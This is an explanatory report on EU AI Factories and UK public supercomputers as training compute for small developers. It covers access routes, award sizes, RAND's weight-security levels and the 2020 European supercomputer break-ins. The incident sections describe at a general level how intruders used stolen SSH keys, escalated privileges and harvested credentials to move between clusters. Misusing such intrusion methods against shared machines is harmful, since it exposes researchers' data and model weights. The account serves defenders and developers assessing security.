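# EU AI Factories, AI gigafactories and UK public AI supercomputers as secure compute for domestic developers

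## What a developer needs from a public supercomputer

A public artificial intelligence (AI) supercomputer is a machine for training AI models. A government pays for all or part of it, and outside users can win or buy time on it. The European Union and the United Kingdom both offer such time to domestic companies too small to build their own machines. Few companies can build one. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the size leading companies work with in 2026, has a price of three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity.

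Europe has three main programmes. The AI Factories are supercomputing centres of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that co-funds public supercomputers. They offer AI hardware, support staff and free access for European start-ups and smaller firms. The AI gigafactories are planned data centres, mostly privately financed, each with the capacity of at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Their tender dates from July 2026, and public bodies will buy computing time from them. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a national pool of two public machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith, the successor to Dawn, in Cambridge.

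A developer considering any of these supercomputers needs to know who may use it, how much time they get, who could access the model's weights while they are on it, and what could be trained there.

### How a training run works

In the simplified account in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a company makes a modern model by building a large computer, using it to pretrain the model on a very large body of data, and then refining the model with further training. In pretraining, the program gives the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next word fragment with the real one, and slightly adjusts billions of numbers to improve the next prediction. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model.

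A single chip would take too long to do the work, so the developer spreads it over thousands of chips, which run for weeks or months and exchange results over a fast internal network at every step. When Meta trained Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights, it used 16,384 H100 chips and had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on the performance of large training runs. That is roughly the failure rate one would expect with so many chips. A typical chip runs for 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or about ten years, between failures, but *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates a 91 per cent chance that a cluster with tens of thousands of chips will break down within three hours.

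A single failure can stop the whole run, so the training program regularly writes a checkpoint, a saved copy from which it can restart. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026), which describes training on the American public supercomputer Aurora, includes in each checkpoint the weights, the state of the optimizer (the running record that determines the size of the next adjustments) and the current step number. Its worked example has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The Aurora team also kept separate copies of the weights alone, so that it could go back to an earlier point if training went wrong. According to *GoCkpt* (2025), Google took a snapshot of its PaLM model in memory every ten minutes and made full saves at longer intervals. A long run can therefore leave behind many copies of the model, most of them unfinished but some nearly as good as the final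 one.

### Units of computing

Public programmes award time in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip on which most AI training runs. Meta's 54 days on 16,384 chips come to about 21 million GPU-hours. GLM-130B, an earlier and smaller model, took 768 chips for 60 days according to *GoCkpt*, or about 1.1 million GPU-hours.

The two totals are not strictly comparable, because GLM-130B ran on an older and slower chip. The H100-equivalent accounts for such differences by expressing any stock of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. For chips that cannot work in 8 bits, it uses their 16-bit speed. Google's TPUv7 chip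 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP rather than in either of these units, because a developer can use many chips briefly or a few for a long time. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A run's total FLOP is its GPU-hours multiplied by the speed of the chip and by the share of that speed that training achieves.

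A frontier-scale training run uses about as much compute as the largest current runs at the leading AI companies. The threshold is less clear than it was because the companies publish little. The largest run whose size Epoch AI can estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, and the institute finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with much less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) added in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the refinement after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov commented there that Anthropic's largest models could have used more,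 since Kaplan said only "most", which seems right. Frontier scale therefore ranges from around 10^26 FLOP to at least five times that, and a developer slightly below that range might still have a very capable model.

### The host as a party to the model's security

A developer that trains on its own machine decides who may log in, who repairs the hardware and what happens to old disks, but on a public supercomputer the host makes most of these decisions. During training, the model's weights are held in the memory of the host's chips. Checkpoints, which are very large, are sent over a storage network to the host's disks, and many other projects may share both the network and the disks. If an administrator backs up those disks, the backup also contains the model.

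Like small developers, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, Epoch AI reports. Some AI companies also still keep copies of model weights on researchers' laptops, but the speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, expects them to confine the weights to data centres. That would remove one weak point but make security depend more on whoever runs the data centre.

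Confidential computing keeps data encrypted or isolated on the chip while a program is using it, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Current chips do this only partly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that the memory protection of Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a trusted area in the host's ordinary processor, and that commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. A developer using such hardware therefore still has to trust the people with physical access to it.

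### What thieves can take, and how

A model's weights are the main target for thieves. The American research organisation RAND explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that this is because they hold, in one file or set of files, the results of everything the developer spent on computing, data and research. To run the model, a thief would then need only enough computing power and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the weights may reveal. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost 78 million dollars, whereas running a model afterwards costs less than half a cent per thousand word fragments.

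Code and data are worth stealing too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) concludes that know-how is harder to contain than model weights because it is scattered through source code, documents, messages and people's heads. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. Frontier companies take much of their data from public sources, so losing it may matter little to them. The loss would matter more to a small firm whose one advantage is a collection of medical or industrial records.

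RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways to get at model weights, nearly all of which attackers have already used. The easiest is to use a stolen login. An attacker tricks a user into giving up a password, guesses it or finds it exposed online, and then works up from an ordinary account to one with wider powers. Sometimes the attack starts on a tenant's own devices, where no host can prevent it. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's home computer, through a flaw in a media program for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

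The threat from other users of the same machine is more specific to public supercomputers. These users already have valid accounts, which an outside attacker would first have to obtain. A flaw in the operating system or a badly set file permission may be enough to let one of them into another user's project. A side channel, which leaks information through timing, power use or stray radio signals, might also expose that project's data, although the experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about how practical such attacks are.

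Administrators can often read what is on the disks because their job requires it. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribing or extorting staff and getting the attacker's own candidate hired, and its experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Suppliers provide hardware, software and maintenance, any of which can give an attacker hidden access. An attacker with physical access can do without many other methods. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the connected device.

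Strength in one of these areas does not make up for weakness in another. RAND gives the example of an otherwise well-defended system that keeps an extra, less secure copy of the weights. The checkpoints saved regularly during a training run could easily become such copies.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to rate how well a system protects a model's weights from theft. Each level is based on the kind of attacker it could probably stop, and includes the protections of the levels below it.

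| Level | Attacker | Examples of protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; a log of who opened what |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights on servers only, with encryption keys in a management system; guards at the data centre |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; an elite outside team that tries to break in |
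| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations, of which the top countries can run more than 100 a year | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for a shared machine. SL2 does not cover insider threats, so a host at that level could stop most outside criminals and still have no defence against a dishonest administrator. RAND wrote its levels for AI companies protecting their own models, but on a public machine the host and the developer share responsibility for security. If the developer keeps a spare checkpoint on an office server, the model is only as secure as that server, even if the host's login system is excellent.

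The levels are also less exact than they look. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder a major state. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

Thiergart and colleagues, a group that includes security staff from the leading AI companies, published a first draft standard for SL5 in March 2026 and want the companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. They propose a network with no outside connection, containing closed "weight enclaves" that each occupy a single building and run only approved and signed code. Staff who work there unescorted go through deep vetting. It is hard to see how a public supercomputer could work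 like that while researchers and start-ups in other cities log in over the internet to run their own code. The realistic question for these programmes is how high a level they can reach below SL5.

### Theft, foreign orders and supply

RAND's five levels measure how well model weights are protected from theft. They do not cover code or training data, and RAND's 2026 study proposes a separate five-level scale for methods and know-how. A developer needs all of these protected from theft. In public debate about European computing, "secure" can also mean free from foreign legal orders or assured of supply.

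Freedom from foreign orders depends on who owns and operates the facility and whose law they answer to. "Sovereignty" in this sense means control by domestic entities under domestic law. A government with power over an operator can watch what passes through its systems or cut users off. Woodward and Rogoyski take this distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International users regained access to the more widely used model only on 1 July. The order concerned finished models, so it is a precedent for rented training machines only by analogy.

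Assured supply means that the chips arrive and the computing time remains available until the run is finished. Supply can fail for political reasons. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped imports of computing power for most countries outside a group of eighteen close allies, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May before its main obligations took effect. Supply can also fail because an award of computing time runs out or a supplier goes bankrupt.

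A machine may have any of these properties without the others. An American cloud company may protect its systems well against theft and still have to obey an order from the American authorities. A supercomputer owned by a European university and housed in Europe answers to no foreign owner, but it may still be poorly secured. A domestically owned machine can also depend on foreign suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the EU's gigafactories will run on imported chips, and they cite a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that national data centres mostly move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

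### Why protection costs small developers most

The cost and effort of security rise steeply from one RAND level to the next, and much of the cost doesn't depend on the size of the company. SL2 already requires qualified security staff available at all hours. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats, and SL4 adds a team that can find unknown software flaws itself. A company with thousands of employees can absorb this, but at a start-up of thirty people, a security team that meets SL3 might be as large as the team that builds the model. Thieves' interest in a model depends on how good it is, regardless of the firm's size, and the EU AI Act legally requires developers of the largest models to provide cybersecurity.

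Small developers also have less bargaining power. Thiergart and colleagues advise companies to press chip makers for security features years before they need them, but this advice suits firms that buy chips by the hundred thousand. A start-up with a grant of GPU-hours has to accept whatever security features the machine already has.

There is a case for public bodies to provide developers' security themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that market forces do not give companies enough reason to pay for security at the level of national defence, and that governments could close the gap through co-funding, guaranteed purchases or shared infrastructure. It considers some of the measures needed for SL5, such as counterintelligence support, to be beyond any private firm. A public supercomputer is already shared infrastructure, so one competent security team could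 protect every start-up using it, at a cost none of them could afford alone. But all their model weights would then depend on the same administrators and login system, and one successful intrusion could expose every project.

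## Access to the EU's AI Factories

According to the Council of the EU, an AI Factory combines an AI supercomputer with a large data centre and a range of services, and the EU can pay up to half the cost of buying and running the supercomputer. *AI Factories Update* (Axner, 2026), a EuroHPC JU presentation, also lists training courses, "data labs" with data ready for AI use, and cloud services for refining and running models. A university or national computing centre usually operates the machine.

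EuroHPC JU was set up in 2018 but had no separate mandate for AI until 2024. In June of that year the EU amended the JU's governing regulation so that it could also acquire, upgrade and operate AI Factories, according to a Commission proposal of July 2025 published by the Council of the EU. During the negotiations, member states asked for special access conditions for start-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), AIwire (2024) reported. The JU's Governing Board, on which the Commission and the participating countries sit, added AI Factories to its work programme in July 2024, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking amends Work Programme* (2024). In February 2024 the JU had also issued a call for hosts for an "industrial-grade" supercomputer, designed for industry with security and confidentiality in mind (EuroHPC JU, 2024), whereas the AI Factories' machines serve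 both scientists and companies.

### The network and its machines

There are 19 AI Factories and 13 smaller Antennas, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*. An Antenna is a national support centre that has no AI supercomputer of its own, so its users work remotely on a partner factory's machine. Britain has one Antenna, attached to the HammerHAI factory in Stuttgart. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports €2.6 billion raised for factories and Antennas, and plans for 15 new supercomputers and one major upgrade.

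Many of the factories do not yet have the machine they were set up to run. In January 2026, according to Axner's list, three relied on supercomputers that EuroHPC JU had already ordered or planned: JUPITER in Germany, Alice Recoque in France and Daedalus in Greece. Only JUPITER was close to production. Six more were offering access to older machines, including MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona and LUMI in Finland, while they waited for new ones. The remaining ten were still waiting for their first machine. In November 2026, the Romanian site Playtech still warned start-ups in *Gigafabricile AI ale Europei* (2026) that not every part of the network was running or had free capacity.

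JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, is by far the largest machine now open to applicants. It has 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to Lemke and Schneider's *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025). Each GH200 combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100, so JUPITER has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. It runs at one exaflop, or a billion billion operations per second, and ranked fifth in the world in June 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers*. In January 2026 the JU counted about 30,000 GPUs in its running machines, most of them in JUPITER, and another 27,000 on the way.

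The newer AI Factory machines vary greatly in size. IT-Online's *Europe deploys a record 35 new Nvidia AI supercomputers* (2026) lists chip counts for several of them from an Nvidia announcement in June.

| Machine | Country | GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | about 24,000 | Running |
| IT4LIA's new machine | Italy | over 8,000 | Announced |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | 4,480 | Running, with an AI upgrade to come |
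| HammerHAI | Germany | over 850 | Announced |
| Mimer | Sweden | 400 | Announced |

The Italian machine is closer to JUPITER than it appears in the table. Nvidia rates it at 82 exaflops for AI training, or about ten petaflops a chip, which is roughly two and a half times an H100 on the same 8-bit measure. The whole machine is therefore equivalent to about 20,000 H100s. The 82 exaflops can't be compared with JUPITER's one exaflop, which comes from the world ranking and is measured in much more precise, and slower, 64-bit arithmetic. HammerHAI and Mimer are small by comparison, and a single large training project could occupy either for months.

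EuroHPC JU expects its largest AI Factories to have around 25,000 advanced chips each. In its July 2025 proposal, the Commission acknowledges that machines of this size can produce only middle-range models, and gives this as its reason for also building gigafactories.

### Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale

A company applies through an online portal to EuroHPC JU, rather than to the factory, and names the machine it wants. Three routes are meant for industry, and they differ mainly in how much computing time they offer.

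Playground is for start-ups, SMEs and companies new to supercomputers. Applicants send a short form explaining why their project fits the call. According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), assessors take applications in order of arrival and check only that the company is eligible and the project is technically feasible. Successful applicants can get access to the machine within two working days, with a small allocation for one, two or three months and help from the factory's staff.

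Fast Lane is for users who already know how to work on a supercomputer. It gives them up to 50,000 GPU-hours on a single machine for one to three months. Applications are first come, first served, and EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* promises approval within four working days. Over three months, 50,000 GPU-hours would run about 23 GPUs continuously, which is enough to fine-tune an existing model or train a small one. *HPC Access*, from Barcelona's BSC AI Factory, recommends Fast Lane for early product versions, applied research and pilot projects.

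Large Scale access is for projects that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours, and lasts at most a year, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. Applicants must show that they need that much computing time and can use it, and a panel of experts then reviews the proposal's technical side and merit. There are two cut-off dates a month. According to Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a grants website's copy of the call, proposals that pass will get access within ten working days of the cut-off. Awards last three, six or twelve months.

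All three routes are free for SMEs and start-ups that work on AI.

### How large an award can be

The Large Scale call limits how many GPU-hours a proposal can request on each machine. In the call's worked example, the limit for MareNostrum 5 is 4,644,864 GPU-hours, but no more than 339,000 are available each month. Using the full amount would take almost fourteen months, which is longer than any award can last. A project could therefore use at most about 4.07 million GPU-hours in a year, equivalent to some 460 GPUs running continuously. Meta used about five times as many GPU-hours during a 54-day period of training Llama 3.

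Even this overstates what an applicant is likely to get. The 339,000 hours appear to be everything MareNostrum 5 offers to the call each month, about a tenth of its GPU time, so one award at the ceiling would leave nothing for anyone else. According to a notice on the call, MareNostrum 5 (the machine in the official example) and the GPU section of LUMI are currently closed to new awards because of exceptionally high demand.

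A company that needs more has other routes, but they are all slower or have more conditions. Regular Access accepts commercial projects, according to *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre. Extreme Scale Access, for the largest requests, is also open to industry under the EuroHPC JU call. But these routes have only two cut-offs a year, and peer review takes four months for Regular Access and six for Extreme Scale, by which time a start-up's plans could easily have changed.

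The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition that closed in April 2026, offered up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year. If that means 2.5 per cent of all the GPUs running or on the way in January 2026, it is about 1,400 chips, or 12.6 million GPU-hours on a mix of old and new hardware. According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, the lead companies had to be established in the EU and under EU control, and had to commit to open science and broad access to the resulting models. That last condition probably rules out developers whose business depends on keeping their weights secret.

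### Who qualifies and who pays

Eligibility depends on where a company is established. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list more than forty eligible countries for the older machines, including the EU's members, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) sets a broader rule for the industrial routes, which are open to companies in an EU country or in one associated with the research programmes Horizon 2020 or Horizon Europe or with the Digital Europe Programme. A British start-up can therefore apply, though it would be wise to check its eligibility for each new machine. Neither rule mentions ownership, so the European subsidiary of a foreign group might also qualify.

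Whether a company pays for access depends on its size. The EU usually defines an SME as a company with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Larger companies can use the machines but pay commercial hourly rates, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. The JU does not quote a common price, and for JUPITER it tells companies to ask the Jülich centre directly. An AI company that grows quickly could lose its free access at about the time it starts planning larger training runs.

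The free hours are also for "innovation purposes". This clearly covers training and testing a model, but probably not running it for paying customers month after month.

Companies share the machines with many other users. In its 2025 presentation, EuroHPC JU reserved up to 30 per cent of its access time for industrial innovation and up to 25 per cent for AI in science. The JU has only part of each machine's time, and the host country keeps the rest. On Karolina, a Czech supercomputer, 35 per cent of capacity goes to EuroHPC calls, according to IT4Innovations' *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025*. A 30 per cent share of that for industrial innovation would be about a tenth of the machine.

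Industry's share of JUPITER is larger. EuroHPC JU pays half the running costs of its biggest systems. If it also gets half the computing time, industry can use up to 15 per cent of JUPITER, equivalent to 3,600 chips or about 31 million GPU-hours a year, shared among all companies in Europe.

Free computing time is a subsidy, and EU law restricts the subsidies that member states may give to individual companies. Granted values Large Scale awards at $150,000 to more than $15 million, whereas the EU's exemption for minor aid covers only up to €300,000 per company over three years. EuroHPC awards probably avoid this restriction, because state-aid rules generally do not count support that an EU joint undertaking manages outside national governments' control. But a government that gives a start-up free hours from its own national share needs to rely on an exemption.

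In return for computing time, users must acknowledge the machine in related publications, contribute to publicity events and write a report at the end of the award. Large Scale users must also write a progress report. These conditions don't require a company to publish its model weights, but a company with valuable training methods should decide in advance how much technical detail to include in its reports.

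Applicants who have won a European Innovation Council Accelerator challenge, an EU funding competition for start-ups, skip the evaluation and get priority.

### A start-up that wants 500,000 GPU-hours

Suppose a company with 40 employees, established in an EU country, wants 500,000 GPU-hours to train a model. It is small enough for free access if it also meets the financial limits. Its request is ten times the Fast Lane maximum, so it will have to use Large Scale.

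A company might first contact its national EuroCC centre, which advises supercomputer users. Europe has more than thirty of these centres, and Stoehr's *AIF User Journey* describes them as the first contact point, which can refer a company to the right AI Factory. The company can also approach a factory directly.

The company then has to choose a machine. The choice matters because the JU awards GPU-hours without adjusting for the speed of the chip. On JUPITER, 500,000 hours provide roughly three times as much computation as on Leonardo in Italy, whose main GPU section uses an older generation of chips. LUMI is closed to new awards, and software written for Nvidia hardware would need adapting to run on its AMD chips. If JUPITER has room, the company should ask for it.

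It would be sensible to try the machine before writing the full proposal. If the company applies for Playground on Monday 5 October 2026, it could be running its first small test by Wednesday. Over the next month, its engineers could move their training program across and measure how well it works on 8, 32 and 128 chips. Granted's guide recommends this order because the measurements then support the Large Scale proposal. They are the best evidence that the company can use so many hours without wasting them.

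The company also has to choose how long the award should last. An award of 500,000 GPU-hours is enough to run about 114 chips constantly for six months, or about 228 for three. A shorter award lets it finish the model sooner but leaves less time to recover from a failed run.

The company submits its proposal by 10:00 on Friday 13 November, the first cut-off that month. If the panel approves the proposal, the company should have an answer by 27 November. If it missed this cut-off, the next would be 30 November, and it would have an answer by 14 December.

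After approval, the host opens user accounts, and the company copies its data to the machine and installs its software. To start training, an engineer submits a job, which is a set of instructions that includes the number of chips required. A scheduling program queues the job until enough chips are free. Supercomputing centres commonly stop any single job after a day or a few days so that others can use the chips, and training then has to restart from the last checkpoint. The first full training job might therefore run in early December, about two months after the company applied.

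At Granted's estimate of around three dollars a GPU-hour, the award would save the company about $1.5 million. The company would still have to pay its own engineers and buy any data it needs. Two EU projects can help. MINERVA gives technical support, and FF+ gives grants to small companies. Both took part in EuroHPC JU's *User Forum Webinar* (2026) in November. The grants are hard to get. One FF+ call for generative AI projects reached its limit of 250 proposals in less than 24 hours, according to CESGA, a Spanish supercomputing centre.

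### How much companies have used the machines

EuroHPC JU has published the total computing time it has awarded but little about who received it. In January 2026, Axner reported that it had awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects since December 2021, an average of about 62,000 per project. A node is one of the computers inside a supercomputer, and a GPU node in EuroHPC's machines has about four GPUs. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) gave the same totals in October, so the January figures were at least three months old.

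These totals cover every kind of EuroHPC access, including weather simulations and drug research, and count some nodes that have no GPUs. They do not separate AI Factory awards from other awards or companies from universities, and they leave out refused applications, so they cannot be used to estimate a start-up's chance of winning a Large Scale award. The waiting times of two, four and ten working days are the JU's targets, and actual waits may differ. The targets also exclude the time a job then spends in the queue.

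The other evidence points to heavy demand. Two of the best-known machines are closed to new awards, and EuroHPC JU's *AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects*, the call for researchers and for companies in EU-funded projects, warns that parts of some machines may be full. The Barcelona factory alone expected up to 2,000 users by 2027, according to BSC AI Factory (2025). The new machines should help meet this demand as they open, though 400 chips in Sweden or 850 in Stuttgart will meet only a small part of it.

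### Whether the factories suit companies

Lemke and Schneider studied the first thirteen factories for the think tank interface and doubt that they will do much for commercial AI. Universities and research institutes dominate the groups that run them. Only three offered companies a link to investors or other funders, and one offered money for early prototypes. Most claim a special focus, yet nine cover at least five sectors. Lemke and Schneider think that the machines suit research and the training of medium-sized models, and that most businesses will find them useful mainly for prototypes and fine-tuning.

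A commercial cloud customer can pay for more chips the same day, but an AI Factory user has a fixed allocation and has to apply again when it runs out. This is a serious drawback for a company with customers to serve. It matters less for a training run whose size is known months ahead, and many start-ups would accept a two-month wait for $1.5 million of free computing.

The machines are also harder to use than a cloud service. *AI Factories: It's time to rethink the Cloud-HPC divide* (2025) argues that they were designed for experts in high-performance computing (HPC), who write parallel programs and know how to configure the hardware themselves. AI engineers at start-ups have mostly learned to work on commercial clouds, so they may spend part of a three-month award learning the system.

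EuroHPC JU's March 2026 presentation, however, describes its access routes as fast, with little paperwork and with priority for start-ups and SMEs. The stated deadline for Large Scale is ten working days, compared with four to six months for the traditional scientific routes. The support staff and planned cloud services could also make the machines easier to use. But faster approval doesn't increase the number of chips, and the shortage of available capacity is likely to be the bigger obstacle for companies that want hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours.

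## Security on shared European supercomputers since the 2020 break-ins

A company that wins time at an AI Factory stores its model on a machine shared with many other projects. In May 2020, intruders broke into shared supercomputers across Europe. Two of the affected centres, Jülich and Stuttgart, now run AI Factories.

### The break-ins of May 2020

On 11 May 2020 the University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, offline. Its supplier, Cray, had found signs of an attack that another site had warned it about, according to *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020). *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the warning went from Jülich to Cray's German office, then to its British office and then to Edinburgh.

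Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, whose cluster, Balena, had about 400 users. By the afternoon of 12 May, Bath's staff knew that one suspect account could also log in to Balena. That evening they saw no sign that the intruders had gained administrator privileges, but they changed their minds the next afternoon and shut the machine down.

In Germany, bwHPC's *IT security incident* listed five systems in Baden-Württemberg that had gone offline, including Hawk in Stuttgart. Jülich also confirmed an incident, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* added reports from Barcelona, Dresden, Munich and the Swiss national centre.

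| Centre | Machine | Closed to users in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| University of Edinburgh | ARCHER | 11 to 21 May |
| University of Bath | Balena | 13 to 22 May |
| LRZ, near Munich | SuperMUC-NG | Mid-May to at least 1 June |
| Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) | ForHLR II, bwUniCluster 2.0 | Mid-May to mid-June |
| University of Duisburg-Essen | magnitUDE | May to September |

The closures differed in kind as well as length. In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), the centre's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, explained that SuperMUC-NG was still running jobs but nobody could log in to collect the results. The University of Duisburg-Essen's machine came back only with restrictions, according to the university's user leaflet, *IT security*. Some centres closed as a precaution. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) reports that the operators of Isambard, a Bristol-led machine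 that predates Isambard-AI, found no evidence of a break-in.

### How the intruders got in

The intruders logged in as real users. Most people connect to a supercomputer through SSH, the standard program for controlling a remote computer, and many use a pair of cryptographic keys instead of a password. The public key is stored on the supercomputer and the private key on the user's machine. Users can protect the private key with a passphrase, but the passphrase is optional, and the supercomputer cannot detect whether a key has one.

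*Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security*, by Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues at KIT, describes what the intruders did after logging in with stolen credentials. KIT had to shut down two machines. The intruders used a small program to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's, then collected anything that might let them into other systems, such as private keys, password hashes, command histories and passwords saved in configuration files. If a private key had no passphrase, they used it straight away. They had also got into some users' laptops and some of the outside servers that send jobs to supercomputers automatically.

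SSH made the next step easier. Davenport points out that it keeps a list of every system a user has visited, and that its settings file often records which username and key to use on each.

The KIT team blamed the lack of strong authentication and the careless handling of keys. Neither is unusual, and a professional criminal could exploit both, so most of the attack was within reach of the attackers that RAND's SL2 is meant to stop. Even so, if a company had been training a model on one of these machines, the intruders could have copied its checkpoints.

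### What remained unknown

Investigators have not publicly established who the intruders were or what they wanted. The incident response team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, reported that a group was using academic machines to mine cryptocurrency, in one case only at night. But The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) reports that a University of Edinburgh spokesman called claims of mining there incorrect, and Buchmüller and colleagues write that most systems contained a backdoor but no mining software. The security company Duo concluded that there were probably two separate sets of attacks, only one of which involved mining. This explanation fits the evidence best, although Davenport suspects the mining was camouflage.

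The intruders connected through machines in China and Poland that they or other attackers had probably compromised. Kranzlmüller said there was no evidence that China was responsible.

It is also unclear whether the intruders took any research data. Edinburgh reported no evidence that they had. Davenport told Bath's management that there was no evidence either way. That seems the safer wording, because one of the files the intruders left behind was probably a tool for altering logs.

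Most of the people who run these machines do not know exactly how the intruders became administrators. Bath put Balena back into service on 22 May without knowing whether its updated software closed the hole. In June 2026 Davenport said that people without access to classified information still did not know what the flaw was. In February 2021 the security firm ESET (2021) described Kobalos, another malware program that had targeted supercomputing clusters, but thought it might be unrelated to the 2020 incidents.

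Kranzlmüller doubted that the intruders were after coronavirus research, partly because outsiders would struggle to use the data and the scientists would publish their results anyway. Neither reason applies to a commercial AI model. He also said that LRZ would notice if a large amount of data left the machine unannounced. A model with 100 billion weights stored at two bytes each takes up only 200 gigabytes, and supercomputer users often move much more than that.

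### Why shared research machines are exposed

A research supercomputer gives accounts to outsiders from many institutions and lets them run their own programs, whereas a company's own server normally runs software the company has chosen for its employees. The supercomputer's users enter through a few shared login nodes and their jobs share a file system, so an intruder with administrator powers on one node can often reach everyone's files.

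The accounts also link the centres. According to Davenport, British researchers start on a university cluster and move on to regional and national machines, and the heaviest users and their students get accounts on as many machines as they can. A key stolen from one laptop may therefore give access to several supercomputers in different countries.

These machines are also hard to keep up to date. Jobs on Balena could run for a week, so clearing all jobs before an update could take a week or more, and Bath did this about once a year. Its operating system was frozen at one version, and the firm that had assembled the machine had gone into liquidation.

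### What the centres changed

All the affected centres had to assume the intruders held valid credentials. Edinburgh cancelled every ARCHER password and key, restored the machine's local disks to their earlier state and scanned the rest. When ARCHER reopened, users needed both a password and a key. In Stuttgart, HLRS's *Password change* gave users until 3 June to replace their credentials. LRZ planned to reopen only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. so staff could watch the system more closely.

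A password and a key are better than either alone, but a thief who controls a user's laptop may be able to take both. KIT also added a one-time code from a separate device or phone app. Its developers built this into the state's login system within six weeks. An ordinary key at KIT now works only for an hour after the user has entered a code. Automated programs cannot type in codes, so KIT gave them special keys. Each key allows a single command from a few approved network addresses, needs an administrator's approval and expires after a month.

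At the HPC-UK meeting on 26 May 2020, research software engineers asked whether two-factor login was excessive and might delay research. According to the notes, it was a reasonable way to stop intruders moving between centres, and American centres already used it widely. The engineers' concern had some basis, since KIT's temporary ban on keys had prevented automated scientific work on its machines. An AI company that uses programs to start and monitor training jobs would face the same problem.

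### Protections at the AI Factory hosts

The main hosts have since tightened access. By 2025, Cineca, the Italian consortium that runs Leonardo, required two-factor login and gave users SSH certificates that expired after 12 hours. Jülich, which runs JUPITER, required users to list the network addresses from which each SSH key would work. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) blocked outgoing connections from MareNostrum 5, which makes it harder for intruders to send out stolen files or move on to another centre.

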